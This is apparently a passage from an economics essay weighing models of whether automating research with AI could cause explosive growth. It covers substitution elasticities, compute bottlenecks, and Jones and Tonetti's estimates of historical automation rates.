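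The research needed for progress in chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades. So although progress needed more and more researchers, each doubling of research came with about five doublings of density. This explains the figure for chips, which may look odd because chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find.

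| What AI takes over | Weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All research outside software and chips | 0.5 | No explosion |
| All software research | about 1 | Borderline |
| 20% of chip research | 1 | Borderline |
| 13% of every activity | 1 | Borderline |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.3 | Explosion |

The top row agrees with a review by Trammell and Korinek, who conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it without automated production. The software research row is the important one for Aschenbrenner's claim. Its sum is about 1, so existing estimates can't settle whether automating software research would be enough by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65%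 for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through building more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. A burst of that size could begin and end inside the AI industry well before it made GDP grow by 20% a year.

A little automation in other sectors can change the result. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years. Near the threshold, growth might take many decades to explode. By contrast, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would only double the steady growth rate.

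A threshold of 13% sounds very low, and it depends on setting σ to 1, an assumption that fits poorly with the twentieth century. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say they consider bottlenecks an important feature of AI's economics. With σ below 1, each additional batch of AI workers adds less to output than the last, and growth trails off. Davidson and his colleagues find that automation can make up for this if it reaches new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti, who put σ well below 1 and base their rate of automation on the historical record, find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly. So the debate is again about the speed of automation, and Aschenbrenner's argument is one reason to think history is a poor guide to it.

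### Chips and experiments

Automated researchers might also run short of chips for experiments. In the equations of Davidson and colleagues, software research needs only labour, human or artificial, and chips matter because AI workers run on them. But real AI researchers also use chips to train models with and without a change to see whether it helps, and some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

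If experiments are essential, a million automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally in software research and σ between them is 0.5. With a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, an unlimited number of researchers would only double the effective research effort. If σ were 0, they would add nothing beyond what the experiments allowed. The software loop would stall because of limited computing power rather than a shortage of people.

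There are some good replies to the objection that AI researchers would be held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, so the researchers would ease the shortage themselves. They could also choose experiments more carefully, as Besiroglu expects scientists in general to do. The supply of computing power is growing too. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. But that pace has depended on spending that has grown much faster than the economy, which can't continue for long unless the economy speeds up too. The efficiency gains also help least if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, since companies tend to use any savings to train larger ones. The objection is strongest against an explosion in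 software alone. If experiments limit progress, the acceleration has to come from making more and better chips, and new chip factories take years to build.

Even with plenty of chips, each trip around the loop takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points out that equations like those of Davidson and colleagues treat improvement as continuous, whereas an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. If that always takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. A true singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time would be fast enough, but cutting it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length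 would not.

Ord's result counts against a literal singularity within six years, but much less against explosive growth as Clancy and Besiroglu defined it, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. If each generation took three months and doubled the amount of AI labour, there would be 24 generations in six years, and AI labour would grow almost 17 million-fold.

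## What the evidence says about bottlenecks

Clancy and Besiroglu both had to guess at two numbers: the elasticity of substitution (σ) and the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti have since tried to estimate both from American data. They are still revising their paper. The January 2026 version set σ at 0.5 and the March version set it at 0.3, and some of the conclusions changed as a result.

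### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use official statistics on output, labour and capital for the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and for agriculture and four other industries. These statistics don't show which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the private sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, close to the 2.3% that Clancy picked for his essay.

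A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at the task faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their machines kept improving at the same pace, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This fits Clancy's view that growth depends on how fast machines take over new tasks.

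Relying on ChatGPT's estimates is the shaky step, and Jones and Tonetti call it "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti take their value for σ from other economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are an upper limit on σ, because they include firms' option of automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fits a σ below 1, which implies that whatever becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income.

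Companies, by contrast, are spending heavily on AI even as its price falls. A study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, found that the price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. The increased spending doesn't necessarily mean that σ is above 1. Computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s while their prices collapsed, probably because they were taking over new tasks. That share fell only later.

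### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, Jones and Tonetti show that GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Once some tasks are perfected, the others limit output. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a later calculation by Charles Jones, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. That implies a σ of about 0.2.

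| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (half of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% | 700% |

The gains look tiny for infinite productivity partly because the formula assumes that people whose cognitive work has become worthless don't take up other work. With a σ of 0.5 and cognitive work at a third of GDP, GDP rises by half under that assumption, but it doubles if these people move into the remaining human jobs and do them as well as anyone. If investment also raises the stock of machines and buildings in line with output, GDP quadruples. With a σ of 0.3 and everything else the same, it ends up 2.7 times as high.

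Over ten years, a fourfold rise is growth of 15% a year, and a 2.7-fold rise is 10%. Both rates are below the 20% that Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive, even on the optimistic assumption that this many office workers could become nurses and electricians within a decade. But these estimates leave out research, which unlimited cognitive work would also speed up.

### Growth that accelerates, but slowly

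Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy where new ideas improve machines, and better machines make it worthwhile to automate more tasks in both research and production. In the January version, output per person is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19% higher by 2060. Growth keeps accelerating for at least 75 years.

This result differs from Clancy's steady growth because here machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as ideas and automation speed each other up.

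Jones and Tonetti simulate one economy where machines end up doing everything, another where people always keep a few percent of the tasks, and a third where the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, as in Clancy's essay. The three economies follow almost the same path for the next 75 years, then diverge widely. With full automation, incomes become infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. If people keep some tasks forever, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

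In the economy where the human share only approaches zero, the outcome depends on a measure of how strongly the loop feeds itself:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growing by 3%, Φ is about 0.98 when σ is 0.3 and 1.3 when σ is 0.5. So changing σ from its January value to its March value reverses the long-run result. Even in the March version, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but it only reaches 2.5% by 2075. A long-run forecast this sensitive to σ isn't very useful, though growth starts slowly in both versions.

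The same case undercuts Clancy's claim that only full automation can make growth accelerate. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even though people always do some of the tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) get a similar result from a model in which machines learn tasks from data. In the case where machines eventually take over everything, each halving of the human share takes longer than the last, but growth still explodes once the economy accumulates capital.

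Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls an updated version "Moore's Law everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in this scenario reaches 13% by 2040, with σ at 0.2. But the March simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

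### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Bayesian Investor argues that AI differs from earlier single-purpose machines, such as the combine harvester, because about a decade ago AI systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to another. On this view, data ending between 2017 and 2023 could barely show the change. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to one prediction, that robots will match typical workers at general physical labour around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

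Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. φ might rise, too, if AI makes it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work.

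The objection about aiming at bottlenecks seems the weakest. Companies have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the 1.7% a year already includes their efforts. The objection about generality is harder to answer with historical data, because no machine has ever been able to learn most jobs. "Moore's Law everywhere" is a partial answer, since it allows for much faster automation than most industries have had. Someone who expects capable robots by 2030 will find even that too slow, and this disagreement can't be settled until we see whether those robots arrive.

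### How much faster research could go

Benjamin Jones, whose work on the burden of knowledge came up earlier, has a model of what AI does to research in particular. In Benjamin Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. If AI becomes infinitely productive at a share γ (gamma) of the tasks, his equation simplifies to

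speed-up = (1 / (1 − γ))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI on half of the tasks makes research four times as fast. A doubling comes from the laboratory no longer having to pay for the automated tasks, which lets it hire twice as many people for the rest. If σ is 0, only this doubling remains. If AI does 90% of the tasks, research is 100 times as fast at a σ of 0.5 and ten times as fast at a σ of 0.

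The formula overestimates the gains for research as a whole, because the world's laboratories can't all hire more people without driving up wages, as a single laboratory can. Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. Making the machines 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% times their share of the research budget, or 0.2% if they take a fifth of it. If AI only gets better at tasks it already does, that share shrinks and each further improvement speeds up research less.

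### How fast and how completely machines take over

According to Jones and Tonetti, retail trade automated 1.6% of its remaining human tasks each year between 1987 and 2017, software automated 3.2%, and the computer industry automated 4.2%. In Clancy's model, if σ is 0.3 and φ is −2, research would have to automate about 42% of its remaining human tasks each year, ten times the computer industry's rate, for technology to grow 20% a year.

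AI may be moving faster than that record suggests, at least in software. Charles Jones noted in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and Coey thinks AI is becoming roughly a digital worker in software engineering. Bayesian Investor points to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. But these observations don't measure the rate of automation, because a system can pass a two-hour exam well before a company can leave a whole project to it.

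In other jobs too, the last tasks can take a long time to automate. In 2005, driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Jones uses the 20 years since then as an example of a slow transformation. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects wages to fall only where AI does every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

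Progress in software counts against Clancy's assumption that automation proceeds at a constant pace. The software industry's automation rate was already rising substantially in the decades that Jones and Tonetti studied, though the rate across the private sector has slowed slightly since 2000. The examples of radiologists and driverless cars support his suspicion that the last few percent of tasks would be the hardest to automate. Progress in software hardly affects his argument about physical processes that take time, because programmers don't have to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover.

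### Clancy's early signs, and productivity

There is some evidence for one of the two early signs that Clancy named in 2024, rapid adoption of AI across many sectors, but the sign is at best partly present. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* called the spread of AI so far "extraordinarily fast" and said that the expected roadblocks didn't seem to exist in practice. Demirer and colleagues found rapid growth in the number of models on sale and of companies supplying them. But they also found that demand varies widely between applications, and the market for AI models can grow quickly even if many sectors barely use them.

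The other sign would be smaller scientific teams. Benjamin Jones thinks AI's ability to draw on many fields at once may be an essential advantage. It might let one researcher work without several specialist co-authors. GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials, is a hint of this, though a laboratory still has to make and test what it proposes. This is a reason to expect smaller teams, but it doesn't show that teams have begun to shrink.

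Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points. Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, estimated 0.7. Even the higher figure is far below explosive growth, but both estimates are now two years old.

Productivity statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that any lasting effect of language models would probably take years to appear in the statistics, and notes that earlier technological revolutions did so only years or decades later, once businesses had reorganised around them. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation would be hard to confirm in any case, because a gain of 4% by 2040 is about 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. Their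 fast simulation, with growth above 6% by 2030, will be easier to check.
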